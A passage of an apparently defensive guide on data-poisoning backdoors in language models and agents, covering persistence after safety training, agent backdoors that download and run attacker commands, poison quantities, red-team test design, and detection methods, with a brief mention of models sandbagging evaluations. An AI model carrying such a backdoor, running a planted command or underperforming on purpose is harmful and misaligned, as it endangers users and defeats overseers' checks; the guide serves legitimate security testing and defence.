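The share of poison did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When the poison outnumbered the clean data, only 7 of 27 did. Using too much poison may therefore make a model misbehave often enough for its users to notice.

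### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Most of this research measures the backdoor soon after the poisoning. Language model developers usually continue training for many more steps, and an attacker who poisoned the pretraining data needs the backdoor to survive all of them.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) made the persistence of backdoors a prominent concern. The researchers fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have backdoors, such as one that made it write insecure code when a trigger was present, and then gave it standard safety training. The backdoors survived, particularly in larger models. But *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that the researchers had planted the backdoors after pretraining, with large amounts of malicious data. The experiment did not test whether someone could plant such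 a backdoor by putting poisoned text on the web.

Zhang and colleagues therefore poisoned the pretraining data itself. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned them into chatbots with clean data. They tried four payloads:

- **Gibberish:** After post-training, the trigger still produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts.
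- **Leaking the prompt:** The trigger made the chatbot repeat the text it had been given. This also survived, and in all but the smallest model it revealed more than a handwritten attack on a clean model did.
- **False or biased beliefs:** The chatbots still favoured the attacker's products and false facts. This attack has no trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks about the subject.
- **Harmful answers:** This backdoor did not measurably survive. The trigger often made the chatbot incoherent, but its answers were no more harmful than those of a clean model.

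All four attacks had the same poison rate, so the payload made a large difference. Safety training directly counters harmful answers, whereas ordinary post-training data does little to train a model out of producing gibberish after a strange string. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the more complex behaviour. They found a clear effect from the gibberish attack even at a poison rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens.

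Souly and colleagues list the lack of realistic post-training as one of the main limitations of their 250-document experiment, but they did test how well their German backdoors lasted. Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor in Pythia, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They then trained the models on German questions with English answers, which directly opposes the payload. This almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and 100 such examples were enough to cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%.

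A developer who doesn't know the payload can't target it so precisely in training. Attackers may also be able to make their backdoors last longer. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that the way an attacker trains a backdoor can affect how well it survives clean post-training. The cautious assumption is that the backdoor survives in full unless a test on the actual training process shows otherwise.

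### A backdoor that makes an agent run commands

Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous payload, a command that downloads and runs a program controlled by the attacker. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with poison making up 0.1% of the tokens. They then post-trained each model on clean data to be an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands, using example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

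The experiments used two kinds of trigger. The first was a rare string, which the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent will read it. The second was ordinary text that can appear in a user's own request, such as a company's name in a file path. The table shows the share of prompts for which the finished agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs. The poisoned documents used to train these models stated the rule in ordinary prose.

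| Model size | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 4B agent's rates per single attempt are lower, at 50.9% with ordinary text and 1.8% with the rare string. Agents trained without poison never produced the command, and the poisoned ones almost never did without the trigger. The poisoned agents also did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

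Stating the rule worked far better than demonstrating it in sample conversations. With demonstrations, the 4B agent's rates were 3.2% for ordinary text and 0.0% for the rare string. A red team that tests only sample conversations could therefore underestimate the risk.

Post-training increased the backdoor's success rate. Just after pretraining, the 4B models with the ordinary-text trigger produced the command on an average of 30.2% of prompts, ranging from 1.3% to 85.0% across runs. After the first stage of post-training, the average was 92.0%. The models had probably already learned the rule but could not yet use the agent's conversation format. Testing only the base model could therefore miss a backdoor that appears once the model is trained as an agent.

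### Results with smaller amounts of poison

At a poison rate of 0.1%, a training set of 100 billion tokens contains 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times the amount in the 250-document experiment. Hu and colleagues used documents of only about 200 tokens each, so the 100-million-token attack took around 500,000 of them. They also tried much smaller amounts.

With only 250 documents, the finished agents never produced the command in any of five runs. But those documents came to only about 50,000 tokens, so this was not a direct repeat of the earlier experiment. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4B agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, which is a measurable but weak backdoor.

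The results between these extremes are hard to interpret. When the researchers put 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare string into the data of one model of each size, the agents produced the command on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts, in order of size. The 20.8% came from the 1.7B model, which averaged 4.0% with ten times as much poison. Each result comes from a single run, so chance could explain much of the pattern.

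They also didn't look for the smallest number of poisoned documents that works with the ordinary-text trigger in the 4B model. They tested about 500,000, which worked very well, and 250, which didn't work at all, so the minimum could be almost anywhere between the two.

Several studies happen to have used around half a million to a million poisoned tokens. Their results differ widely:

| Study and model | Poisoned tokens | Poison rate by tokens | Payload | Result |
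|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13B | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Gibberish | Strong effect; realistic post-training not tested |
| Hu and colleagues, 4B | 500,000 | 0.0005% | Running a command | 1.4% of prompts after post-training, in at least one of 32 attempts |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3B | 520,000 | 0.001% | Preferring one brand | 11.2 points before fine-tuning, 2.3 points after |
| Zhang and colleagues, up to 7B | 1 million | 0.001% | Gibberish | Clear effect after post-training |

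The table suggests that the payload matters a lot. Gibberish is easy to learn because almost any random output counts as a success, while the agent has to reproduce a particular command in a new format. But the models, triggers and measures also differ, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to the payload.

### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to backdoor. In an earlier study, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on partly harmful data and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more quickly. Larger models generally learn more from each example, and this may also be true of poisoned examples.

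Graf and colleagues got a different result when they tested whether poisoned web comments could make a model favour one company over a competitor. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using 40 distinct poisoned texts for each of three pairs of companies. They asked the models new questions and measured how often they gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's company.

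At a poison rate of 0.1% by tokens, this share rose by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data. The smallest model kept 7.4 points of the shift, or about 40%. The 709M model kept 0.9 points and the 1.3B model kept 2.6, both less than 15% of the shift. Each pair of companies had only 20 test questions, so differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance, but the overall decline is fairly clear.

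Several differences between the studies might explain the disagreement:

- **Payload and trigger:** Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command that needs a trigger. A preference between companies has no trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning may affect it more directly.
- **Measurement:** Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two given answers. Hu and colleagues checked whether the agent produced the command in any of 32 attempts, which can turn a small probability into a high success rate.
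- **Amount of training:** Graf and colleagues gave larger models more text and more poison. All three sizes in the main experiment by Hu and colleagues trained on the same amount of both.
- **Variety:** Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts many times. Hu and colleagues generated documents on 10,000 topics in 50 styles, which may have taught the models a more general rule.

None of these fully settles the matter. Zhang and colleagues also planted beliefs without a trigger, and these survived post-training in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They used a wider range of questions than Graf and colleagues did, which may be part of the reason, but neither study tested variety separately. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to prompt leaking, but size had no clear effect on their other attacks. For now, a red team shouldn't assume that a larger model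 is safer, or that a result from a small model is an upper limit.

### Making an estimate for one's own system

An assessor can use these results to choose which amounts of poison to test and to identify who could supply them. For example, suppose the coding-agent company described earlier fine-tunes its model on 40,000 examples, 2,000 from each of 20 contractors.

1. **Define the attack.** The assessor writes down the payload, the trigger, the stage of training and what would count as a success. Here, a contractor wants the agent to run an extra command when a certain phrase appears. One success in 32 attempts might be serious if the agent can delete files, but matter less if a person approves each command.

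2. **Find the closest published results.** The payload and the stage of training should match as closely as possible. The experiment by Pallakonda and colleagues is the closest here, with no successful backdoors below 750 examples and frequent ones from about 1,000. The 30 to 90 examples that worked in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues are a warning that simpler payloads may need far fewer.

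3. **Convert the result into the right unit.** For fine-tuning, this is usually the number of examples. For pretraining, the assessor should work out both documents and tokens and plan for whichever is easier for the attacker. The percentage is still worth recording, but the assessor shouldn't scale up the amount of poison just because the training set is larger.

4. **Work out what the attacker must submit.** If reviewers accept 80% of a contractor's work, the contractor has to submit 1,250 poisoned examples to get 1,000 into the dataset. That is within the 2,000 that each contractor supplies, so one person could plausibly do it. For web data, the assessor divides by the inclusion probability instead.

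5. **Don't subtract anything for later training.** If the company plans a further round of clean fine-tuning, the estimate should still assume that the backdoor survives. The company can lower the estimate later if its own tests support that.

6. **Test a range of amounts.** The company could try 50, 250, 750 and 1,500 poisoned examples, with several random seeds for each. The lowest amount that works in any run is more useful to a cautious planner than the average. If even 50 works, the company should test smaller amounts.

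A red team can also use the estimate to judge which safeguards would help. A limit of 500 examples per contractor would prevent one person from supplying the 750 that Pallakonda and colleagues needed, although two contractors working together could still supply that many. The limit would not stop a backdoor that needs only 50 examples.

For poison planted in web comments, the number of pages an attacker must attempt depends on the payload. The 190,000 attempted pages calculated earlier are enough for only 250 documents. Getting in the 2,500 documents that produced a weak backdoor in the 4B agent would take about 1.9 million pages, and the 500,000 documents in the full attack would take about 385 million. Reporting only the 190,000 figure would make the attack on agents look far easier than the evidence suggests, but reporting only the 385 million would ignore the possibility that a much smaller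 amount of poison would work.

It is also risky to estimate the real probability of an attack by multiplying success rates from different studies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) combines published experiments into possible attack paths "without assuming that success probabilities transfer across experiments". An assessor can do the same by giving a range for each step and naming the experiment it came from.

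### Limits for frontier models

The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. If 420,000 poisoned tokens were also enough for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the poison rate would be about 0.0000028%, nearly 60 times lower than the lowest rate at which the attack worked in the experiments. The number of poisoned documents needed may stay nearly constant at that scale, but nobody has published a test of it. Souly and colleagues also expect larger training sets to give attackers more places to plant poison, which would make it easier to supply a fixed number of documents.

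Frontier models go through much more post-training than any of the models described here, which could make a backdoor either more or less likely to last. Many developers also add a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses more high-quality data. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how poison would fare in that stage. They expect large models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but base this on only three model sizes, up to 4 billion parameters.

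The payloads were simple too. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command, and they don't know whether an attacker could plant a behaviour that adapts to each situation, such as adding a different subtle flaw to every program the agent writes. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the near-constant number of poisoned documents applies to more complex behaviour.

Only the developers of the largest models can test most of this directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these developers include harmless backdoors at several poison rates in their large training runs, then check which ones still work in the finished model. Each developer could then estimate from its own results how much poison is needed for a lasting effect, given its data, model size and post-training.

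## Running a poisoning test and reading the result

The coding-agent company now has four amounts of poison to try: 50, 250, 750 and 1,500 examples in a fine-tuning set of 40,000. Training a model with each amount is fairly easy. It is harder to keep the poisoned models away from real users and to tell whether the poison caused a model's behavior.

### Setting up the test

The team starts with a written scope, signed by the system's owner. It lists the pipeline, the people who may handle the poisoned data, the dates, the amounts of poison and the conditions for stopping early. It should also define success, so that nobody picks the most striking measure afterwards. If the test uses a vendor's fine-tuning service, the team also needs the vendor's consent, because the service runs on the vendor's computers. Submitting poison under a real contractor's name could get that person blamed, so the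 team should create a test account.

Next, the team copies the pipeline to machines that can't reach production storage or the internet. The copy needs the real filters, duplicate removal and training settings, because small differences can change the result. For example, Souly and colleagues found that poison at the end of a fine-tuning run was much less effective when the learning rate fell steadily than when it stayed constant. The OWASP AI Exchange guide also advises checking that each control works under normal conditions before attacking it. Otherwise, if poison gets through, the team can't tell whether a filter missed it or was never running.

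The payload should be harmless and easy to recognise. Switching from English to German is a good choice for a chatbot, since a program can check the language and the result depends little on how capable the model is. It also works at any stage of training, whereas a backdoor that produces harmful answers is hard to measure in a base model, which may continue a harmful text even without a trigger.

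The amount of poison an attack needs depends partly on its payload, so a test that uses a language switch may be a poor guide to attacks on an agent that runs commands. The company should add a second payload closer to the one it fears, such as creating an empty file in the test environment.

Every poisoned example needs an identifier in a separate register. The text itself should carry no visible mark, because the model might learn the mark as part of the trigger and a filter might catch it. Before training, the team removes the registered examples from a copy of the poisoned set and checks that the remaining data matches the original clean set exactly. If the pipeline rewrites or merges text, the identifiers have to stay attached to it as metadata.

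The team also trains a clean control, a model trained in the same way but without the poisoned samples. Ideally, the team replaces each of those samples with its ordinary version, with no trigger or payload, so that both models train for the same number of steps. With five random seeds for each of the four amounts of poison and five clean controls, the company needs 4 × 5 + 5 = 25 training runs.

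When the test ends, the team deletes the poisoned weights, including intermediate checkpoints, backups and any models trained from them. It should also delete the models' outputs if someone might later use them as training data. OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends a chain of custody, a record of where data and models came from and who handled them. The team can also release only weights whose fingerprints are on an approved list, so that a forgotten test model can't reach users. It can keep the poison set under restricted access until it has tested the fix.

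### Why the test stays off the public web

A red team should never plant poison on public websites, even harmless poison. Other developers' crawlers may copy it, and those developers haven't agreed to take part. Deleting the page later doesn't remove it from archives or from models already trained on it. The team would also learn little from a public test, because it might wait months for a crawl and still not know why the text did or didn't reach the training set.

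Simulation can replace most of a test on live sites. The team can insert text into saved pages, as Graf and colleagues did, and run those pages through an isolated copy of the pipeline. It can use past edits and corrections to estimate how long bad text usually stays online, as Carlini and colleagues did in studying Wikipedia. It can also use logs from a website the company owns to measure how often crawlers return. None of these methods shows how a live site's moderators would react to a new attack, so the estimate should keep a range for that step.

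Pretraining is harder to simulate because it takes so much computing. The 4-billion-parameter model of Hu and colleagues took 4.5 days to pretrain on 16 high-end processors, but under eight hours to fine-tune on eight. A tester can use less by resuming an open model's pretraining from a saved checkpoint. Souly and colleagues did this with Pythia, loading the optimiser's saved state as well as the weights. They started from three different points in its training, and with the same learning rate the model learned the backdoor after about the same amount of poison each time. The shortcut is therefore reasonable for comparing attacks, though it leaves out everything that happens between the checkpoint and the finished product.

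### What to measure

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Attack success with the trigger (A₁) | Triggered trials that produce the payload ÷ all triggered trials |
| Attack success without the trigger (A₀) | Untriggered trials that produce the payload ÷ all untriggered trials |
| Accuracy on clean inputs | Correct answers on clean inputs ÷ all clean inputs |
| Near-miss accuracy | Near-miss trials with normal behaviour ÷ all near-miss trials |
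| Success in at least one of k attempts | 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate per attempt |

The attack's success rate with the trigger (A₁) means little without the rate when the trigger is absent (A₀). *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models. One 12-billion-parameter model had a trigger meant to stop it refusing harmful requests. It complied with 79% of these requests when the trigger was present and 45% when it was absent, so the trigger added only 34 percentage points.

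The clean control shows whether the trigger text itself has an effect. Putting the two comparisons together gives

effect of the backdoor = (A₁ − A₀ in the poisoned model) − (A₁ − A₀ in the clean control).

If the poisoned model produces the payload on 62% of triggered prompts and 4% of untriggered ones, and the clean control does so on 5% and 3%, the trigger raises the rate by 58 percentage points in the poisoned model and 2 in the control. The effect is the difference between these, 56 points.

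Testing random strings in the trigger's place is also worthwhile. Hughes and colleagues had a model that was supposed to call harmful prompts "safe" only when the trigger was present, but 97% of the random strings they tried also changed its answer. Hu and colleagues used a more careful substitute, an ordinary identifier, because their rare trigger arrived inside a short block of text, such as a chat message. On the same tasks with the identifier in the trigger's place, the poisoned agents produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts, so the surrounding text was not responsible for the attack.

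Accuracy on clean inputs shows how much the attack reduces ordinary performance. The reduction is often small, as with the BadNets road-sign model. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in several simple classifiers of handwritten digits worked almost every time and changed clean accuracy by at most 1.15 percentage points. In a similar test on pictures of clothing, the largest loss was 3.3 points, with 20% of the data poisoned.

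Souly and colleagues use "clean accuracy" for the share of untriggered outputs that don't switch language, which is 1 − A₀. The name can be confusing, because a model that answers every question wrongly in English could have perfect clean accuracy.

Near-miss triggers differ slightly from the real one, for example by a changed word. A precise backdoor isn't activated by them, which makes it harder to find by accident. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on phrases that refer to Joe Biden and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated it up to 97% of the time. The model had apparently learned a broader category than the one in the poisoned examples.

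The timing of a near-miss test also matters. In Pythia, near-miss accuracy fell just after poisoning but recovered quickly during further clean training, while the real trigger lost its effect only slowly. A team that tests too early could conclude that a backdoor is easier to set off by accident than it will be in the finished model.

### Repeated attempts

Attackers often get many chances. If an agent runs the payload in 0.35% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is

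1 − (1 − 0.0035)³² ≈ 10.6%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that every prompt has the same success rate, but real prompts' success rates differ a lot. In one training run by Hu and colleagues, the 4B agent with the rare trigger produced the command in 3.96% of attempts. If every prompt had had that rate, about 73% of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 20.0% did. Among those prompts, the average success rate was about 20%.

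For a given average success rate, the formula's result is highest when every prompt has the same rate, so it gives an upper limit when rates differ between prompts. The team should measure success over k attempts directly where possible, and report both rates. It should also look at which prompts succeed, because an attacker who can choose the task would choose one of those. The untriggered and clean-control tests need the same k, or the comparison will favour the condition with more attempts.

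### When nothing happens

Suppose the payload never appears in 1,000 trials. A model with a true rate of p would get through n trials without a success with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.3%.

If an attack fails in all n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3/n. A thousand failures give a limit of 0.3%, and the team needs about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. At a 0.3% success rate, an attacker with 32 attempts would still succeed at least once about 9% of the time, so 1,000 failures don't show that an agent is safe if it can delete files. The trials should also use different prompts, because the team learns very little about other prompts from a thousand attempts at the same ten.

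More prompts can't make up for too few training runs. Hu and colleagues trained three 1.7B agents with the ordinary-text trigger, differing only in random seed, and their success rates over 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Each rate came from 995 prompts and had a margin of error of only about three points, so nearly all the uncertainty came from the training.

If none of five training runs produces a backdoor, the true share that would could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%, at 95% confidence. The company should therefore report each run separately and describe the result as "no backdoor in five runs" rather than as proof that the amount of poisoned data is safe.

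### A blind exercise for the defenders

These measurements show what the poison does to a model, but not whether anyone would have noticed it. To find out, the organisation can run a blind exercise. The red team plants the poison without telling the blue team (the people responsible for detecting attacks) and records which control detects it and when.

One or two people outside both teams know the plan and can stop the exercise. Alerts from the isolated copy go into the same queue as alerts from production, so the analysts can't tell them apart. The red team should also send through some clean batches, because a blue team that flags every batch would otherwise appear to have a perfect record.

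The log should give the time of every step. A reviewer who rejects the poisoned examples on the day they arrive saves the company a training run, whereas a check on the finished model may come after the company has paid for that run. The log should also record why a control raised an alert. If a duplicate filter removes the poison only because the red team reused the same sentences, a more careful attacker would get past it.

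Detection is of little use without a response. When an attack succeeds but raises an alert, the OWASP AI Exchange guide lets testers take into account the response and its speed. If the duplicate filter raises an alert on Monday and nobody reads it until the model ships on Friday, the company's response process has failed even though the filter worked.

A single exercise can't give a reliable detection rate. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar contest in which a blue team tried to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The contest had only ten models and one blue team, and nobody could repeat it once that team knew the answers. The paper also warns that methods that work after the answers are known might not have worked in the blind contest. An organisation that wants a reliable rate needs many planted batches, varied attacks and analysts who haven't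 seen earlier batches.

### How tests mislead

**The amount of poison is often unrealistic.** In most of the *ToxScreen* models, 10% of the examples were poisoned. For the coding-agent company that would be 4,000 examples, the entire output of two contractors. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests a defence for image classifiers at rates from 1% to 50% and describes 1% as "extremely low". For clean-label attacks it measures the rate within the target class instead of the whole dataset, so its percentages aren't all comparable. A defence that works against large amounts of poison may fail against small amounts because there is less to detect.

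**The test poison may bypass the real filters.** Hu and colleagues added their poisoned documents to FineWeb after its builders had filtered it. This was a sensible way to study what poison does once it is in the training set, but it doesn't show how much would get past the filters. A red team should submit its examples at the point where an attacker would, then report how many it submitted and how many reached training.

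**Automated judges make mistakes.** Suppose a judge recognises 95% of real payloads but also reports one in 2% of harmless outputs. If the true success rate is 0.5%, the judge will report

0.95 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.995 ≈ 2.5%,

or five times the real figure. Using the same judge on the clean control will reveal most of this error, and people should check a sample of the outputs by hand.

The results of simple text searches need checking too. Hu and colleagues counted a success when a program found the attacker's command in the output, then used a language model to check whether the commands would run. Of the commands produced with the ordinary-text trigger, 98.5% passed, compared with 93.7% of those produced with the rare string.

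**A team without a clean control can blame the poison for damage that ordinary training caused.** Souly and colleagues gave a Llama model 100 easy science questions. It got 95% right before fine-tuning and 75% after fine-tuning on data that included poison, while a model fine-tuned without poison got only 50%. Fine-tuning had made the models worse at giving the letter of a multiple-choice answer, and the researchers suspect that the poisoned data did less harm because it was more varied.

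**A test on a base model can overstate or understate the strength of a backdoor in the finished product.** Later training greatly strengthened the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents but nearly erased the German backdoor in Pythia. If developers will train the model further, the team should run that training before drawing conclusions about the product.

A red team that copies a published test can also copy its weaknesses. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on one of two collections of tiny images. Researchers rarely tested defences against clean-label attacks or attackers who knew about the defence. When Abad and colleagues repeated some of the tests with harder data and stealthier attacks, the defences did substantially worse. A red team should therefore include at least one attack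 designed to get past the company's own controls, and should use test prompts that don't closely resemble the poisoned examples.

### Writing up a finding

A useful finding lets another team repeat the test and lets the system's owner decide what to do. The OWASP AI Exchange guide asks for reproduction steps and observed rates instead of a single pass or fail, and warns against dismissing a severe outcome just because it was rare. The write-up should also give the attacker's assumed access, the versions of the model and data, the number of trials behind each rate and the result of every training run. For the coding-agent company, a summary with invented figures might read:

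> One test account submitted 940 poisoned examples, and 752 passed review. In three of five training runs, the finished agent then created the test file on 41–88% of 500 new tasks containing the trigger, with one attempt per task. In the other two runs, it did so on less than 2%. It never created the file without the trigger, and neither did the agents from five clean control runs (0 of 2,500 trials in each case). With 250 examples, none of five runs produced the backdoor, which doesn't rule out success in later runs. No reviewer raised an alarm. The duplicate filter flagged 12 examples nine days after submission, two days after training had begun. We did not test contractors working together, or triggers in web pages. We recommend limiting each contractor to 250 examples until a second person has reviewed a sample of their work, and repeating the test once the limit is in place.

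## Checking training data before it is used

The sample write-up above recommends limiting each contractor to 250 examples until someone has reviewed their work. That check needs only a record of who wrote what. Other checks need the text itself, a model trained on the suspect data, or an example of the misbehaviour. Running them in that order makes sense because the early ones take little effort and don't require a guess about what the poison looks like.

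### Records, signatures and limits

*AI Data Security* (2025) covers most of the record-keeping controls. The US National Security Agency wrote this guide with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guide recommends keeping a signed log of where data came from and how it has changed. People can add entries to the log but can't alter old ones. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier signs the original data, and whoever revises it signs the new version. If the signatures fail a check before a training run, the developer should stop the run and audit the data.

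At the coding-agent company, contractors could sign each batch when they submit it, and reviewers could sign it when they approve it. If someone then changed an example in the shared upload folder, the signatures would no longer match. But a malicious contractor can also sign a poisoned batch, so a valid signature proves only where the data came from and that nobody has altered it since.

Crawled web pages are harder to check because they have no trusted original version to compare with. The NSA guide suggests looking for agreement between sources, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the developer would also lose any data that appears on only one site. The guide advises organisations not to use web-crawled data they can't check properly until better ways of establishing trust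 exist.

Waiting before using new data gives other people time to notice a problem. Carlini and colleagues estimate that a day's delay would catch most bad edits to Wikipedia. It wouldn't help with a page on the attacker's own website, because nobody else is checking it. The email provider in the earlier example could hold back reports from new accounts for a few weeks, which would also give it time to close fake ones.

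Per-contributor limits work best when it is hard for one person to pose as several. A contractor would have to recruit colleagues or steal their logins to get around the limit, but where anyone can open an account, an attacker can open more.

The guide also recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned data. The results of Souly and colleagues make this advice doubtful for backdoors, but adding clean data may help more against attacks that depend on the share of bad data, such as random label flipping.

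For a downloaded model, the guide suggests asking the developer to certify that the training set contained no known compromised data. Such a certification can't cover poison the developer never found, and a company that has only the weights must test the model instead of the data.

### Duplicates and strange text

The next checks need only the text. Deduplication removes repeated documents, including near-copies with small changes. It works well against an attacker who posts the same paragraph thousands of times. It could have removed nearly all the poison in the company-preference test by Graf and colleagues, which repeated a few dozen short texts. It would have removed far less of the poison that Hu and colleagues generated, because those texts were varied. Anyone with a language model can easily produce such variety.

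Quality filters remove text that looks badly written or machine-generated. Some use a classifier, and others remove text with high perplexity. A filter that scores whole pages may let through a short planted comment on a good page, as the simulated web comments showed.

Natural-sounding triggers are harder to filter out. *BhashaGuard* (Layek, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested two triggers on Hindi text classifiers, a rare word and an ordinary sentence such as "I bought last week" at the end of a product review. The rare word worked up to 68.4% of the time and the sentence up to 98.9%. A filter that used perplexity scores from several language models cut the average success rates by 46.4% and 44.1% respectively, but many attacks still succeeded. The filter also has to suit the language, because a model trained mostly on English may give high perplexity scores to a lot of harmless Hindi.

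### Indirect poisoning

A developer might also search the data for suspicious triggers and payloads, but this works only if the data contains them. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data.

They started with the gradient for the secret pair, then searched for other text that would push the weights in nearly the same direction, by maximising

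cos(∇L(secret response | secret prompt), ∇L(poisoned text)).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and the cosine is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. When the cosine is close to 1, training on the poisoned text has much the same effect as training on the secret pair.

The researchers trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poisoned. To test a model, they gave it the secret prompt and checked whether each token of the response was among the 20 to which the model assigned the highest probabilities. A clean model should pass this test for about 20 in 49,136 tokens, or 0.04%. The 1.4-billion-parameter model passed so often that the probability of a clean model passing as often was about 10⁻⁵⁵. Poisoning hardly changed its scores on ordinary benchmarks.

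Bouaziz and colleagues developed the method so dataset owners could prove that someone had trained on their data. An attacker could use it too, but would need to know the victim's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and train a similar model first. The experiment didn't include post-training, and having the right token among 20 candidates is a much weaker result than making an agent run a command.

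The poisoned texts were also mostly jumbled words, and an existing quality classifier marked every one of them as low quality. A filter that many developers already use would have removed all the poison, even though a search for the secret phrase would have found none of it. Such filters may become less effective if attackers learn to make the texts more fluent.

### Spectral signatures

Statistical detection needs a model trained on the suspect data. The developer can train a small one on an isolated copy, then use what it has learned to look for odd examples. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, describe a method for image classifiers:

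1. Train a classifier on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take all the images with one label, such as "bird", and record the features that a late layer of the network computes for each.
3. Subtract the average features of that group from each image's features.
4. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
5. Give each image a score, the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
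6. Remove the images with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the most poisoned images the developer thinks there could be.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for the other labels, then train a new classifier on what is left.

The method works because a classifier that has learned to detect the trigger amplifies it in its features, so the poisoned images are far from the clean ones. The method failed when Tran and colleagues applied it to raw pixels, which don't show this separation.

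Suppose the features of clean "bird" images have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the poisoned images lie 10 units away in one direction. If 5% of the images are poisoned, they raise the variance in that direction by 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75, to 5.75. That direction stands out, and a typical poisoned image scores (10 − 0.5)², or about 90, while most clean images score below 7. But if 0.01% are poisoned, the variance rises only to 1.01. In real data, that increase would be too small to distinguish from ordinary differences between pictures of birds.

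Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the two groups when

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where the μs are the groups' average features, σ² is the greatest variance within either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the label. At a share of 5%, the averages must be about 11σ apart. At 0.05%, they must be about 110σ apart. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also work with smaller gaps.

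In tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes with 5,000 training images each, the method removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images in most runs that included 250 of them. The worst reported run left 57, but the retrained model gave the attacker's answer for only 2.0% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% for a clean model. To get this result, the developer has to remove 375 images from each class, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are harmless.

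### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues also start by training a model on the suspect data. They record the activations of its last hidden layer for each example, group them by label and reduce them to a few dimensions. A standard clustering program then divides each group in two.

The program always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the developer has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. There are three ways to do this:

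- **Compare their sizes.** Clean data tends to split roughly in half, whereas poison usually forms a much smaller cluster.
- **Measure how well they separate.** A silhouette score is high when examples are much closer to their own cluster than to the other. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest treating scores above about 0.10 to 0.15 as suspicious.
- **Retrain without one cluster.** If the new model classifies most of the removed "speed limit" signs as stop signs, their labels are probably false.

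A person can also look at the clusters. In the road-sign test, a mosaic of images from the suspicious cluster showed stop signs with sticky notes on them. Clustering separated the poisoned data from the clean data more than 99% of the time in these experiments, without needing a trusted clean dataset.

### Poison that doesn't form a cluster

Both methods assume that the features of poisoned examples are similar to each other and differ from those of clean examples with the same label. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents attacks designed to break this assumption.

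Researchers added the trigger to some images but kept the correct labels. The trigger then no longer reliably predicted the attacker's class, so the model's output had to depend on the rest of the image too. This made the poisoned images' features more like those of clean ones. The researchers also used weak or partial triggers that varied from image to image, so that the poisoned images' features would not form a tight cluster. The attacker presents the full trigger only when using the backdoor.

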